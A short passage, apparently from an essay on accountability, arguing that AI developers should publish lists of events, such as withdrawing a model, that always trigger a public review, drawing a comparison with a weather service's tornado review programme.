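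A law can help, but the tornado programme already had one. Outsiders also need to be able to tell when a review is missing, and the weather service's loose criteria prevent that. If a developer has published a list of events that always start a review, and withdrawing a model is on it, a journalist can ask the day after a withdrawal why no review charter has been published.
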